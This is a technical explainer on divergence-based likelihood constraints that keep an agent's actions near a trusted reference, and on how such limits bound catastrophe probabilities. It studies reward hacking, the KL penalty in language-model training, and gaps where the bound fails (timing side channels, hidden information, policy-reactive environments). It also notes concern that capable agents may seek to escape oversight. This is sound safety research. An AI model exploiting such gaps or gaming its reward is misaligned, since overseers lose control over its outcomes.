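# How a limit on an agent's action distribution limits the probability of outcomes in the world

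## Actions, outcomes and the reference distribution

A likelihood constraint is a rule that keeps an artificial agent's actions statistically close to those of a trusted source, such as a team of human operators or a model that imitates them. The agent still pursues an objective, but the rule limits how much probability it can move onto actions that the trusted source would seldom take. The rule applies only to actions, but it matters for AI safety because of its effect on outcomes. If two agents act alike in the same world, any outcome should be about as likely with one as with the other, including accidents nobody thought to list. The idea combines reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, with information theory, which provides exact measures of how far apart two probability distributions are.

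### Why designers want an agent near trusted behaviour

The reward that designers write down usually only approximates what they want, and an agent that maximises it can behave very differently from what they intended. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) collects examples. A simulated humanoid rewarded for walking moved in bizarre ways. Some agents have earned high reward by exploiting errors in a simulator, but achieved little in the real world. Systems that pick social media links to maximise clicks have succeeded, but have also affected people in ways their designers didn't intend. Cohen and colleagues expect worse from more capable agents, which would likely recognise an incentive to escape oversight and take over the process that sets their reward.

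A designer who could list every bad outcome could attach a penalty to each. Impact measures need no such list because they score how much an action changes the world. A likelihood constraint relies instead on behaviour that people already find tolerable. If the operators almost never cause a certain catastrophe, an agent that acts nearly as they do should almost never cause it either. Cohen and colleagues require only that the trusted policy avoid the particular outcomes at issue, and it may be mediocre in every other respect. However, the constraint also rules out the best policies for the objective whenever they involve behaviour unlike anything the trusted policy does.

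### Two actions and one catastrophe

In a small example, an agent chooses once between a safe action a and a risky action b. The agent policy, written π, is the probability distribution from which the agent draws its action. It gives b probability 0.10 and a probability 0.90. The reference distribution, written β, is the action distribution of the trusted source in the same situation. Here the trusted source is the operators, who take b with probability 0.01 and a with probability 0.99.

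An outcome is any description of what happens in the world after the agent has acted. It can be as detailed as a full history of the next ten years or as coarse as "catastrophe" or "no catastrophe". The environment channel gives the probability of each outcome for each action. In information theory, a channel is anything that turns an input into a random output. In the example, catastrophe follows action b with probability 0.02 and never follows action a. The channel is the same for the agent and an operator, so b is equally dangerous whichever of them takes it.

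An event E is a set of outcomes, here all those in which the catastrophe happens. Events can be quite specific. Cohen and colleagues give the example of the histories after which the next action will probably send an email to the White House. The base risk p₀ is the probability of the event when the actions come from the reference distribution, and the agent risk p₁ is its probability when they come from the agent policy:

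p₀ = 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.0002

p₁ = 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.002

The operators cause the catastrophe once in 5,000 choices and the agent once in 500. The agent causes it ten times as often because it chooses b ten times as often, and only b can lead to the catastrophe.

Outside a toy case, nobody knows the equivalent of the 0.02 figure, and often nobody knows which actions correspond to b. The two action distributions are much easier to determine. For instance, when the agent and the reference are both language models, a programmer can compute the probability that each assigns to the same piece of text. Designers can therefore compute and enforce a limit on actions without a model of the world.

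### Five measures of divergence

A divergence is a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and positive when they differ. Most of the common divergences are computed from the likelihood ratio, which is the agent's probability for an action divided by the reference's. The ratio is 0.10/0.01 = 10 for action b and 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, for action a.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over samples from the agent's own distribution. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

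KL(π||β) = 0.10 × ln 10 + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) = 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144 nats

Suppose an observer sees some actions and tries to tell whether they came from the agent's distribution π or the reference distribution β. If they came from π, KL(π||β) is the average evidence for π that each action provides.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. For a finite set of actions, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each action.

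TV(π, β) = ½ × (|0.10 − 0.01| + |0.90 − 0.99|) = 0.09

The total variation distance never exceeds 1 and is the same whichever distribution comes first. The chi-squared divergence squares the difference between the agent's and the reference probability of each action, divides by the reference probability, and sums the results. Extra probability on an action that is rare under the reference distribution therefore increases the divergence more than the same extra probability on a common one.

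χ²(π||β) = 0.09²/0.01 + 0.09²/0.99 = 0.810 + 0.008 = 0.818

The Rényi divergences have a parameter α, called the order. For α other than 1, the divergence is 1/(α − 1) times the logarithm of the sum of π^α × β^(1−α) over all actions. At order 2, it is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence.

D₂(π||β) = ln(0.10²/0.01 + 0.90²/0.99) = ln 1.818 = 0.598 nats

The Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the max-divergence as α goes to infinity. The max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio over all actions.

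D∞(π||β) = ln(0.10/0.01) = ln 10 = 2.303 nats

The KL divergence averages over actions, so it can be small even when the probability ratio is large for a rare action. A cap on the max-divergence limits the ratio for every action. A quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction of the reference distribution ranked by estimated utility, satisfies such a cap by construction.

In *Information Theory*, Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) treat KL divergence, total variation and chi-squared as members of one family, the f-divergences, and cover the Rényi divergences in the same chapter. For the same pair of distributions here, these divergences range from 0.09 to 2.303. A divergence budget D, the largest divergence that a likelihood constraint allows, can therefore only be interpreted if we know which divergence it limits. This agent would be within a budget of 0.5 under KL divergence or total variation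 but would exceed it under the other three.

### KL divergence in its two directions

KL divergence is not symmetric. With the roles exchanged, the average runs over the reference's draws:

KL(β||π) = 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.10) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.90) = −0.023 + 0.094 = 0.071 nats

That is about half the value of KL(π||β), and either divergence can be infinite while the other is small. If the operators never took b and the agent still took it one time in ten, KL(π||β) would be infinite and KL(β||π) would be 0.105 nats. If the operators took b one time in a hundred, as before, and the agent never took it, KL(π||β) would be 0.010 nats and KL(β||π) would be infinite.

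A limit on KL(π||β) stops the agent from taking actions the reference would not take, but does little to stop it from dropping actions the reference takes. The machine-learning literature calls this direction the reverse KL, or zero-forcing, and calls KL(β||π) the forward KL, or zero-avoiding. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a paper on chess programs that play without search, uses the forward direction because it forces the program to keep some probability on every move that an earlier model rated as promising, which suits exploration. The reverse direction is the natural choice for an agent whose objective may be wrong, because the danger then lies mostly in new behaviour.

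However, *ARMOR* (2026), which tracks the KL divergence in both directions during language model training, points out that the reverse KL does not penalise a policy for missing valid parts of the reference's behaviour. A policy can collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty, provided that the reference already contained them. If the trusted source is safe because its behaviour is varied, or because it occasionally takes a precaution, a small reverse KL does not guarantee that the agent will keep that variety or precaution.

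A limit on total variation is weaker than a limit on KL(π||β) at blocking new behaviour. If the operators never took b, a total variation limit of 0.09 would still let the agent take b with probability 0.09. Cohen and colleagues prove that when an agent maximises its objective under a total variation limit, the only actions that gain probability are optimal under that objective. If the objective is wrong, those are the actions to worry about. If KL(π||β) is finite, the agent never takes an action that has zero probability under the reference. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models usually give every token (a word or piece of a word) some probability, though the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. For such models, making unfamiliar behaviour more likely can add a lot to the KL divergence, but the constraint seldom rules that behaviour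 out.

### The KL penalty on language models

The most familiar use of these ideas is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a language model on example responses. They then train a reward model, which predicts which responses people prefer, and adjust the language model to score well on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for adding a KL penalty at this stage: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The reference is often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and staying near it also keeps the policy among the kinds of response on which the reward model was trained. The quantity to maximise is

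average reward − λ × KL(π||β)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Papers usually write this weight as β, a letter that here stands for the reference distribution.) *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the formula to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which Ziegler and colleagues adapted to language models in 2019.

The policy that maximises this quantity gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/λ), as Lambert derives in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training. In the running example, the reward for b must exceed the reward for a by about 2.4λ to raise the probability of b from 0.01 to 0.10. If an error in the reward model pushes the gap to 10λ, the probability of b rises above 0.99. A large enough error in the reward can therefore outweigh the penalty. Cohen and colleagues found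 in their experiments that a fixed penalty ceased to matter once the agent had found a strategy with high enough reward, so they replaced it with a policy architecture that cannot exceed a set KL limit. The 2019 work instead set a target for the KL divergence and used a controller that raised λ whenever the measured value overshot. Lambert reports that current practice has moved to a small fixed weight or to no KL term at all.

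Training without a KL penalty has become common. In 2024 Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were KL-regularised agents, which is no longer true. Much recent training rewards a model for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, and Lambert judges such rewards much less prone to exploitation than a learned reward model. Developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty for that reason and to speed up learning. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes removing it from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement", and according to Lambert the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his co-authors found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set the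 penalty to zero. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four studies from 2025 that report better performance without the penalty.

Other developers have kept the KL penalty. The objective in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) includes one whose best strength varies by domain, and a weak penalty or none sometimes works better for mathematics. *CARE-RFT* (2026) found that the penalty preserved a model's calibration and factual accuracy but reduced its gains on mathematical reasoning. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) argues that removing the penalty is often unwise because unconstrained optimisation tends to drift into incoherent text. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty for stability but periodically replaces the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy. After a few such resets, the penalty keeps the agent close to its own recent behaviour,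 which may be quite different from anything a person decided to trust.

The same difficulty affects the methods that have replaced the penalty. *Tmax* (2026) excludes tokens from the training update when the model in training diverges too far from the copy that generates its text, by an approximate total variation measure. This limits the model's divergence only from a copy of itself. GLM-5's final training stage is closer to the older penalty, because it rewards the model for text to which its earlier checkpoints assign a higher probability than it does. Averaged over the model's own samples, this reward is the negative of a reverse KL divergence to those checkpoints.

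Engineers mostly keep or drop the penalty based on stability and benchmark scores, so its popularity is weak evidence of its value as a safeguard. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides some direct evidence, which is discouraging. It describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a flawed judge model, with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking, meaning high scores without the quality they should reflect, at every weight. However, the experiment tested only a soft penalty over a limited range of weights, so the result may not apply to a hard limit.

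### From close actions to a limit on every event

Under a hard budget, the designers choose a reference whose base risk they are willing to accept and keep the agent's divergence from it below D. An action has the same consequences whether the agent or the reference takes it, so by the data-processing inequality, their outcome distributions diverge no more than their action distributions do. Any event is a set of outcomes, so D and the event's probability under the reference, p₀, together limit its probability under the agent, p₁. This limit applies to the catastrophe in the example and to events that no one has described.

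## How the environment carries the limit from actions to outcomes

The agent and the reference act through the same environment channel, so the data-processing inequality gives

KL(outcomes) ≤ KL(actions)

Each side measures the agent's divergence from the reference. In the running example the right-hand side is 0.1445 nats. Catastrophe has probability 0.002 with the agent and 0.0002 with the operators, so the left-hand side is much smaller:

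KL(outcomes) = 0.002 × ln(0.002/0.0002) + 0.998 × ln(0.998/0.9998) = 0.0028 nats

Polyanskiy and Wu explain the inequality by pointing out that clean data make two distributions easier to tell apart than noisy data do. The channel can make the agent harder to distinguish from the reference, but not easier. When the agent acts, an observer gains an average of 0.1445 nats of evidence about who is acting from seeing each choice, but only 0.0028 nats from learning whether the catastrophe happened.

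### Proof by the chain rule

The proof applies the chain rule for KL divergence twice. The rule splits the divergence between two distributions over pairs into the divergence for one member of the pair plus the divergence for the other member given the first, averaged over the agent's draws. Either member can come first.

Let W(o|a) be the probability that the environment channel gives to outcome o after action a. The agent then produces the pair (a, o) with probability π(a)W(o|a), and the reference produces it with probability β(a)W(o|a). With the action first, the chain rule gives

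KL(actions and outcomes) = KL(actions) + 0

The second part is zero because, once the action is known, the outcome has the same distribution W in both cases. The likelihood ratio shows the same thing: W cancels from π(a)W(o|a) / β(a)W(o|a) and leaves π(a)/β(a). With the outcome first, the rule gives

KL(actions and outcomes) = KL(outcomes) + R

R is the KL divergence between two distributions over actions, averaged over the agent's outcomes. The first is what an observer would infer from the outcome if the agent had acted, and the second is what the observer would infer if the reference had acted. Since both lines describe the same quantity, KL(actions) = KL(outcomes) + R. An average of KL divergences cannot be negative, so KL(outcomes) is at most KL(actions).

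The remainder R measures how much about the action can't be inferred from the outcome. In the example, an observer who sees a catastrophe knows that the action was b, whether the agent or an operator chose it, so catastrophes add nothing to R. After an uneventful day, the probability that the action was b is 0.0982 if the agent chose it and 0.0098 if an operator did. The divergence between these two distributions over actions is 0.1420 nats. Multiplying it by 0.998, the probability of an uneventful day with the agent, gives an R of 0.1417 nats. Adding the 0.0028 nats of divergence between the outcome distributions gives 0.1445 nats, the divergence between the action distributions.

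W cancels out in this proof, so nobody has to model the channel, even though it may include the weather, financial markets and the decisions of millions of people over decades. The designers also don't have to settle on a description of outcomes in advance. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves that the divergence between two distributions on a detailed space is the least upper bound of the divergences obtained by sorting that space into finitely many classes. A limit on actions therefore applies to both fine and coarse descriptions of outcomes. The coarsest useful description records only whether an event happened, and applying the limit to that description gives the limit on single events.

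### Which divergences obey the inequality

Polyanskiy and Wu show that all f-divergences obey the data-processing inequality, and van Erven and Harremoës show the same for Rényi divergences of every order from zero to infinity. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2020), in *Fano's Inequality for Random Variables*, call the f-divergence result folklore and take their proof from a 1966 paper by Ali and Silvey.

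The general reason is that an outcome's likelihood ratio is an average of the likelihood ratios of the actions that could have led to it. In the example, when the operators act, 0.98% of uneventful days follow b and 99.02% follow a. Weighting the ratios 10 and 0.909 by these shares gives 0.998, which matches the ratio computed directly, 0.998/0.9998. An f-divergence applies a convex function to the ratios, so it can't rise when averaging pulls them closer together. The largest ratio can't rise either, because an average never exceeds its largest term.

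How much each divergence falls depends on the divergence:

| Divergence | Actions | Outcomes | Outcomes ÷ actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.09 | 0.0018 | 0.020 |
| KL | 0.1445 | 0.0028 | 0.019 |
| Chi-squared | 0.818 | 0.0162 | 0.020 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.598 | 0.0161 | 0.027 |
| Max-divergence | 2.303 | 2.303 | 1 |

The max-divergence does not fall at all, because the catastrophe has the same ratio of 10 as b, its only cause.

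Some natural measures of difference do not obey the inequality. Suppose designers limited the sum of squared differences between the two sets of action probabilities. An agent might give each of 100 harmful actions 0.001 more probability than the reference does, and each of 100 harmless actions 0.001 less. The sum over actions is 0.0002. If all the harmful actions lead to the same accident and all the harmless ones lead to the same safe outcome, the agent causes the accident with 0.1 more probability, and the sum over outcomes is 0.02, a hundred times larger. A limit on this measure could therefore look strict but still allow a large difference in outcomes. Total variation is 0.1 whether it is measured over actions or outcomes.

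### When the outcome keeps the whole difference

The two sides of the inequality are equal when R is zero, which means that the agent and the reference have the same distribution over actions given the outcome. The outcome is then a sufficient statistic for telling the two apart, because also knowing the action would add no evidence.

The outcome divergence equals the action divergence when the outcome reveals the action. If b always caused the catastrophe and a never did, the probabilities of catastrophe would be 0.10 and 0.01, and the outcome divergence would be the full 0.1445 nats. The same holds in the original example if the outcome includes a log of the agent's choices. A complete history of the next ten years would usually include such a log, so the two divergences are often equal when outcomes are described in great detail.

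The outcome can also merge actions without losing information about who acted, if the actions have the same likelihood ratio. Suppose b comes in two versions, and the agent takes each with probability 0.05 while the operators take each with probability 0.005. The ratio is 10 for both versions, so an outcome that reveals b but not the version distinguishes the agent from the operators as well as one that reveals both.

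These cases show that improving on the plain inequality requires some knowledge of the environment. For any pair of action distributions, some channel preserves the whole divergence, and a designer who knows nothing about the channel has to allow for that possibility.

### Noisy environments and contraction coefficients

Most channels lose some of the difference, and a strong data-processing inequality puts a number on the loss. Polyanskiy and Wu define the contraction coefficient of a channel, η, as the largest ratio of output divergence to input divergence over all pairs of input distributions. The inequality then becomes

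KL(outcomes) ≤ η × KL(actions)

which improves on the plain version whenever η is below 1. Contraction coefficients are generally hard to compute, but the one for total variation has a simple formula. It is the largest total variation distance between the outcome distributions that any two actions produce. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) traces this number, the Dobrushin coefficient, to a paper by Dobrushin from 1956. It is also an upper limit on the contraction coefficient of every other f-divergence, including KL.

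The example has only two actions, and catastrophe has probability 0.02 after b and zero after a, so the Dobrushin coefficient is 0.02. The outcome divergence is therefore at most 0.02 × 0.1445 = 0.0029 nats, close to the true value of 0.0028. The coefficient does not apply to Rényi divergences. In the last two rows of the table, the ratio is 0.027 at order 2 and 1 for the max-divergence.

The Dobrushin coefficient can overstate how much KL divergence passes from actions to outcomes. For example, a faulty switch that does the opposite of the chosen command one time in ten has a Dobrushin coefficient of 0.8 but a KL coefficient of 0.64. If an action reaches the outcome through a chain of such switches, their coefficients multiply, so ten switches leave at most 0.64¹⁰, or about 1%, of the KL divergence. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) derives limits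 for networks, where influence can travel by several routes at once.

These coefficients require a model of the environment, which is a problem for safety. If designers estimated the danger of b at 0.02 and it was really 0.5, the outcome divergence would be 0.071 nats, about 25 times what they expected. The plain inequality would still hold, because 0.071 is less than 0.1445.

A larger set of actions can loosen the bound further. Suppose a third action, c, causes the catastrophe for certain. Because c and a have no outcome in common, the Dobrushin coefficient rises to 1, even if neither the agent nor the operators ever take c.

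Polyanskiy and Wu also define a coefficient for one fixed input distribution, which suits this problem better because the designers choose the reference. But it is still a worst case over all possible agents. If the operators take c once in a million choices, an agent that always takes c has an action divergence of 13.8 nats and an outcome divergence of 8.5, so this coefficient is above 0.6. A similar problem arises for any agent with access to a few drastic actions. Strong inequalities are most useful where engineers have added the noise themselves and can measure it, and much less useful for an agent acting in the open world.

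### The agent and the reference must face the same channel

The zero in the proof requires that a given action lead to exactly the same distribution of outcomes whether it comes from the agent or from the reference. This condition is easy to break without noticing, for example by giving the agent information that the operators lack.

Suppose that b causes the catastrophe only when a valve is open, which it is 2% of the time. The operators can't see the valve, so they take b one time in a hundred whether it is open or closed, and their risk is still 0.0002. The agent has a sensor on the valve. It takes b half the time when the valve is open and never when it is closed, so overall it also takes b one time in a hundred. If we compare only how often each action is taken overall, the two distributions are identical and the divergence is zero. Yet the agent causes the catastrophe with probability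 0.01, fifty times as often as the operators.

This example doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, which applies only when both action distributions pass through the same channel. Here the channels differ, because action b leads to catastrophe 2% of the time when an operator takes it and every time when the agent does. Comparing the distributions separately in each situation fixes this. With the valve open, the agent takes b with probability 0.5 and the operators with probability 0.01, a divergence of 1.61 nats. With the valve closed, the divergence is 0.01 nats. The average over both situations is 0.042 nats, which is above the outcome divergence of 0.029 nats, as the inequality requires. Designers should therefore compute the reference's action probabilities given everything the agent has observed, as they do when they feed the same text to two language models.

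The reference must also act in the agent's circumstances. Past records show how often operators took each action, but the theorem compares the agent with what would happen if the operators acted now, in its place. The same email may have a different effect when the recipient knows that a machine wrote it than when a known colleague sends it. If so, the sender's identity is part of the channel, and the agent and the operators act through different channels.

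### What counts as an action

The "action" in the theorem has to include every way the agent affects the world. Designers usually compute the divergence over an official output, such as text or a motor command, but a computer can also affect the world through its response time, power draw, heat and writes to shared memory.

Timing is enough to cause a problem. Suppose that an agent and a human operator choose between a and b with identical probabilities, but the operator always takes at least a minute and the agent always answers within a second. The divergence over choices is zero. The chain rule gives the divergence over choices and response times together:

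KL(choices and times) = KL(choices) + average KL(times given the choice)

The second part is infinite because the agent always answers at speeds that the operator never reaches. This doesn't matter if nothing else depends on the timing. But if the agent's orders reach a market before everyone else's, or its supervisors can't keep up with it, timing affects the outcome, and a limit on choices alone doesn't guarantee any limit on the outcome's probability.

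Designers can deal with some side effects by making them the same for every agent. A buffer that holds each answer and releases it on a fixed schedule removes response time as a route to the outside world, but it doesn't remove other routes, such as the load on a shared processor. When the reference is another model on the same hardware, most side effects will be similar anyway.

When the reference is a group of people, an exact match is impossible because no person has the electrical and computational side effects of a server. Designers then have to argue that the remaining differences don't matter for the outcomes they care about. They are then making a claim about the environment, but a much weaker one than a full model would require.

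### Environments that react to the policy

The outcome must also depend only on the action, not on the policy that produced it. Reinforcement learning normally assumes this. In the general framework of *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, the probability of what the agent perceives next depends only on the history and the agent's latest action.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens without this assumption. One of its examples is a self-driving car tested in a trial that mixes careful and aggressive days at random. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they behave the same on both. Once thousands of cars that always drive carefully are on the road, drivers know that these cars rarely take risks and may cut in front of them more often, which makes the same careful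 manoeuvre less safe than it was in the trial.

If W_π is the channel when the agent's policy is in use and W_β the channel under the reference, the zero in the proof becomes a positive term:

KL(outcomes) ≤ KL(actions) + average KL(W_π(·|a) || W_β(·|a))

The average is over the agent's actions. The extra term measures how much the world's response to a given action depends on the policy that produced it, and a likelihood constraint does not limit this term.

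Newcomb's problem, which Nozick published in 1969, shows how large the term can be. A player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds a small prize. A predictor has already put a large prize in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability that the policy takes it alone.

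Suppose the operators take both boxes with probability 0.01 and the agent does so with probability 0.10, the same figures as for b. The action divergence is 0.1445 nats. The opaque box is empty with probability 0.01 for the operators and 0.10 for the agent, whichever action they then take, so the extra term is also 0.1445 nats. Each of the four possible payoffs corresponds to a single combination of action and box contents, so the outcome divergence is the full sum of the two terms, 0.289 nats. This is twice what a budget on actions would permit.

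A predictor could fill the box in this way by drawing its own action from the policy. The policy would then affect the world through two draws while the budget covers only one, which explains the doubling. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda et al., 2021) studies a general class of such environments, which can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done.

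If the predictor can access the policy only by drawing a fixed number k of independent samples, counting each sample as an action repairs the theorem but raises the limit to (k + 1) times the action divergence. The limit is still useful for one or two samples, but with 100 it rises to 14.6 nats, which is far too loose to rule out most disasters.

The extra term can even be infinite. In the running example, suppose that other people have studied the agent's published policy and found a way to exploit its usual choice, so that action a leads to the catastrophe 10% of the time. Action a remains harmless when the operators take it, because nobody has studied their habits. The agent risk rises to 0.092, and the outcome divergence is 0.48 nats, more than three times the action divergence. Nobody could have detected this from a limit on the action probabilities, because the harm comes through an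 action that the operators take even more often than the agent does.

Training does not necessarily lead an agent to the policy with the best outcome. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays more than taking only the opaque box under any fixed policy, but a policy of always taking both pays less than one of always taking only the opaque box. Bell and colleagues prove that the usual algorithms, which learn a value for each action, can settle only on a policy whose actions are the best ones given that policy, which here means taking both boxes. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites this result as a reason to evaluate whole policies instead of single actions.

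A separate line of research models the environment's reaction. It grew out of performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict, which *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) credits to Perdomo and colleagues in 2020. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea to agents whose deployment changes both their rewards and how the environment moves between states. It proves that its method, repeatedly retraining the agent, converges if the environment changes smoothly with the policy's occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state and action.

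With a smoothness assumption, the argument could hold here too. If, for every action, the divergence between the two channels were at most L times the divergence between the policies, the outcome divergence would be at most (1 + L) times the action divergence. But L is a property of the environment, so designers would have to measure or assume it, and early measurements may be misleading. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models environments that adjust gradually to a new policy. In such an environment, the channel could look unchanged for weeks after deployment, until people had learned what to expect from the agent.

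It is uncertain how often this matters in practice. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that most work on reinforcement learning ignores the deployed policy's effect on the environment. Bell and colleagues believe that such effects are common wherever AI systems deal with people or with each other, but that in most real situations only part of the environment responds to the policy. Most of what surrounds a self-driving car, for example, responds to the car's actions rather than its policy.

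Many apparent reactions to a policy are also reactions to earlier actions. A driver who cuts in front of self-driving cars because they have always given way has learned this from the cars' behaviour. If designers count all those earlier manoeuvres as actions, including those of every other car running the same software, the driver's reaction is an ordinary consequence of those actions, so the theorem covers it, but the divergence grows with the number of actions. The theorem does not cover reactions that do not depend on those actions, such as those of someone who has read the source code, run a private copy of the agent or studied the manufacturer's description of it.

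## How the limit applies to any single event

Whether an event happened is a yes-or-no question about the outcome, and answering it is itself a channel with two outputs. This channel turns every outcome in E into "yes" and every other outcome into "no". Joined to the environment channel, it forms a single channel from actions to answers, in which action a produces "yes" with the probability that a leads to the event. The agent's actions then produce a coin that lands on "yes" with probability p₁, and the reference's actions produce one that does so with probability p₀. By the data-processing inequality, the two coins diverge no more than the two action distributions do. For KL divergence, this means

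kl(p₁, p₀) ≤ KL(π||β)

where kl(p₁, p₀) = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) is the KL divergence between the coins.

Designers can compute the right side, which is 0.1445 nats in the running example. If they also have a figure for the base risk p₀, the agent risk p₁ is the only unknown. The limit on the event's probability is the largest p₁ that satisfies the inequality.

Polyanskiy and Wu derive this two-outcome inequality from data processing. They mostly use it in the other direction, to show that two distributions must be far apart if an event is likely under one and rare under the other. For example, an agent can't raise the risk of catastrophe from 0.0002 to 0.5 without diverging from the operators by at least 3.57 nats.

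The same reduction works for every divergence that obeys the data-processing inequality. With p₀ fixed, an f-divergence between the coins never decreases as p₁ moves away from p₀ in either direction. The permitted values of p₁ therefore form an interval around p₀, and the upper end of that interval is the limit on p₁. *Generalizing the Fano inequality further* (Bongole, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2026) takes the fact about f-divergences from earlier work by Chen and colleagues.

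### What each divergence allows

The total variation distance between two coins is the difference between their probabilities of "yes". If the action distributions are within δ of each other,

p₁ ≤ p₀ + δ

which is 0.0002 + 0.09 = 0.0902 in the example. The allowance δ is the same however rare the event is.

For the chi-squared divergence, the value for two coins is (p₁ − p₀)²/(p₀(1 − p₀)). Solving for p₁ gives

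p₁ ≤ p₀ + √(χ² p₀(1 − p₀))

or 0.0002 + 0.0128 = 0.0130. This allowance shrinks with the base risk and vanishes when the base risk is zero.

The Rényi divergence of order α takes one more step. If it is at most D for the actions, and α is above 1, then

p₁^α p₀^(1−α) + (1 − p₁)^α (1 − p₀)^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)D)

Neither term on the left can be negative, so the inequality still holds without the second one. Rearranging what remains gives

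p₁ ≤ (p₀ e^D)^((α−1)/α)

At order 2, the limit is √(0.0002 × 1.818) = 0.0191. The order-2 divergence contains the same information as chi-squared, so this limit is higher than the chi-squared limit of 0.0130 only because of the dropped term. Higher orders give lower limits here. The agent's divergence is 1.727 nats at order 5, which gives a limit of 0.0044, and 2.047 nats at order 10, which gives 0.0030.

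As the order grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the formula becomes the one for the max-divergence:

p₁ ≤ e^D p₀

This also follows because no outcome can have a higher likelihood ratio than the largest one among the actions. That ratio is 10 in the example, so the limit is 10 × 0.0002 = 0.002, which equals the agent risk. Systems that cap this ratio rely on the same formula.

A budget on KL(π||β) leads to an equation with no tidy solution. With p₀ at 0.0002, kl(p₁, p₀) starts at 0.0002 nats when p₁ is 0, falls to zero when p₁ equals p₀, and then climbs to ln(1/p₀), or 8.52 nats, when p₁ is 1. The limit is the larger root of

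kl(p₁, p₀) = D

which a computer finds in a few steps by repeatedly halving an interval. For D = 0.1445 the root is 0.0346, so the budget would allow a risk of about 3.5% when the true figure is 0.2%. Once D reaches ln(1/p₀), the budget does not limit the event at all.

With the roles exchanged, a budget on KL(β||π) requires kl(p₀, p₁) ≤ D. When the base risk is zero, this reduces to −ln(1 − p₁) ≤ D, or

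p₁ ≤ 1 − e^(−D)

The limit is only slightly higher for a small base risk than for a base risk of zero. In the example, KL(β||π) is 0.0713 nats, which allows a risk of 6.9% if the operators never cause the catastrophe and 7.0% if they cause it with probability 0.0002. With a budget of 1 nat, an agent could have a 63% chance of causing a disaster that the operators would never cause. A designer who picks this direction of the KL divergence therefore gets little benefit from a reference that never causes the catastrophe.

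For each divergence, the table gives the limit on the catastrophe's probability when the budget equals the agent's actual divergence from the operators.

| Divergence | Value for the actions | Limit on agent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.09 | 9.0% |
| KL(β‖π) | 0.0713 | 7.0% |
| KL(π‖β) | 0.1445 | 3.5% |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.598 | 1.9% |
| Chi-squared | 0.818 | 1.3% |
| Max-divergence | 2.303 | 0.2% |

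All six rows describe the same agent, so they show how much we can learn about its risk from each number, not how budgets of equal size compare. A max-divergence budget of 0.1445 nats would be much stricter than a KL budget of the same size. It would allow a risk of only 0.023%, and this agent would exceed that budget.

Because "E did not happen" is also an event, a budget limits how far a probability can fall as well as how far it can rise. Suppose the operators report a certain kind of fault half the time. An agent within 0.1445 nats of them, measured by KL(π||β), must report it at least 23.8% of the time. But the same budget would let the agent entirely stop taking any precaution that the operators take less than 13.5% of the time. A cap of 10 on the likelihood ratio is worse here, since it would let the agent stop taking even a precaution that the operators take 90% of the time.

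### When the KL limit is exact

Despite the gap between 3.5% and 0.2%, no better proof would give a lower KL limit, because some agents in some environments reach the limit exactly. Suppose that the catastrophe now comes only from a different action, c, which always causes it and which the operators take with probability 0.0002, so the base risk is unchanged.

To construct the worst agent within the budget, let p* be the larger root, 0.0346. Multiply the reference's probability for c by p*/p₀, which is 173, and its probability for every other action by (1 − p*)/(1 − p₀), or about 0.966. The new probabilities add up to 1, and the agent causes the catastrophe with probability p*. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio takes only two values, so its average over the agent's actions is

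p* ln(p*/p₀) + (1 − p*) ln((1 − p*)/(1 − p₀)) = kl(p*, p₀) = D

The agent uses the whole budget of 0.1445 nats and reaches the limit of 3.46%, about 17 times the agent risk in the original example.

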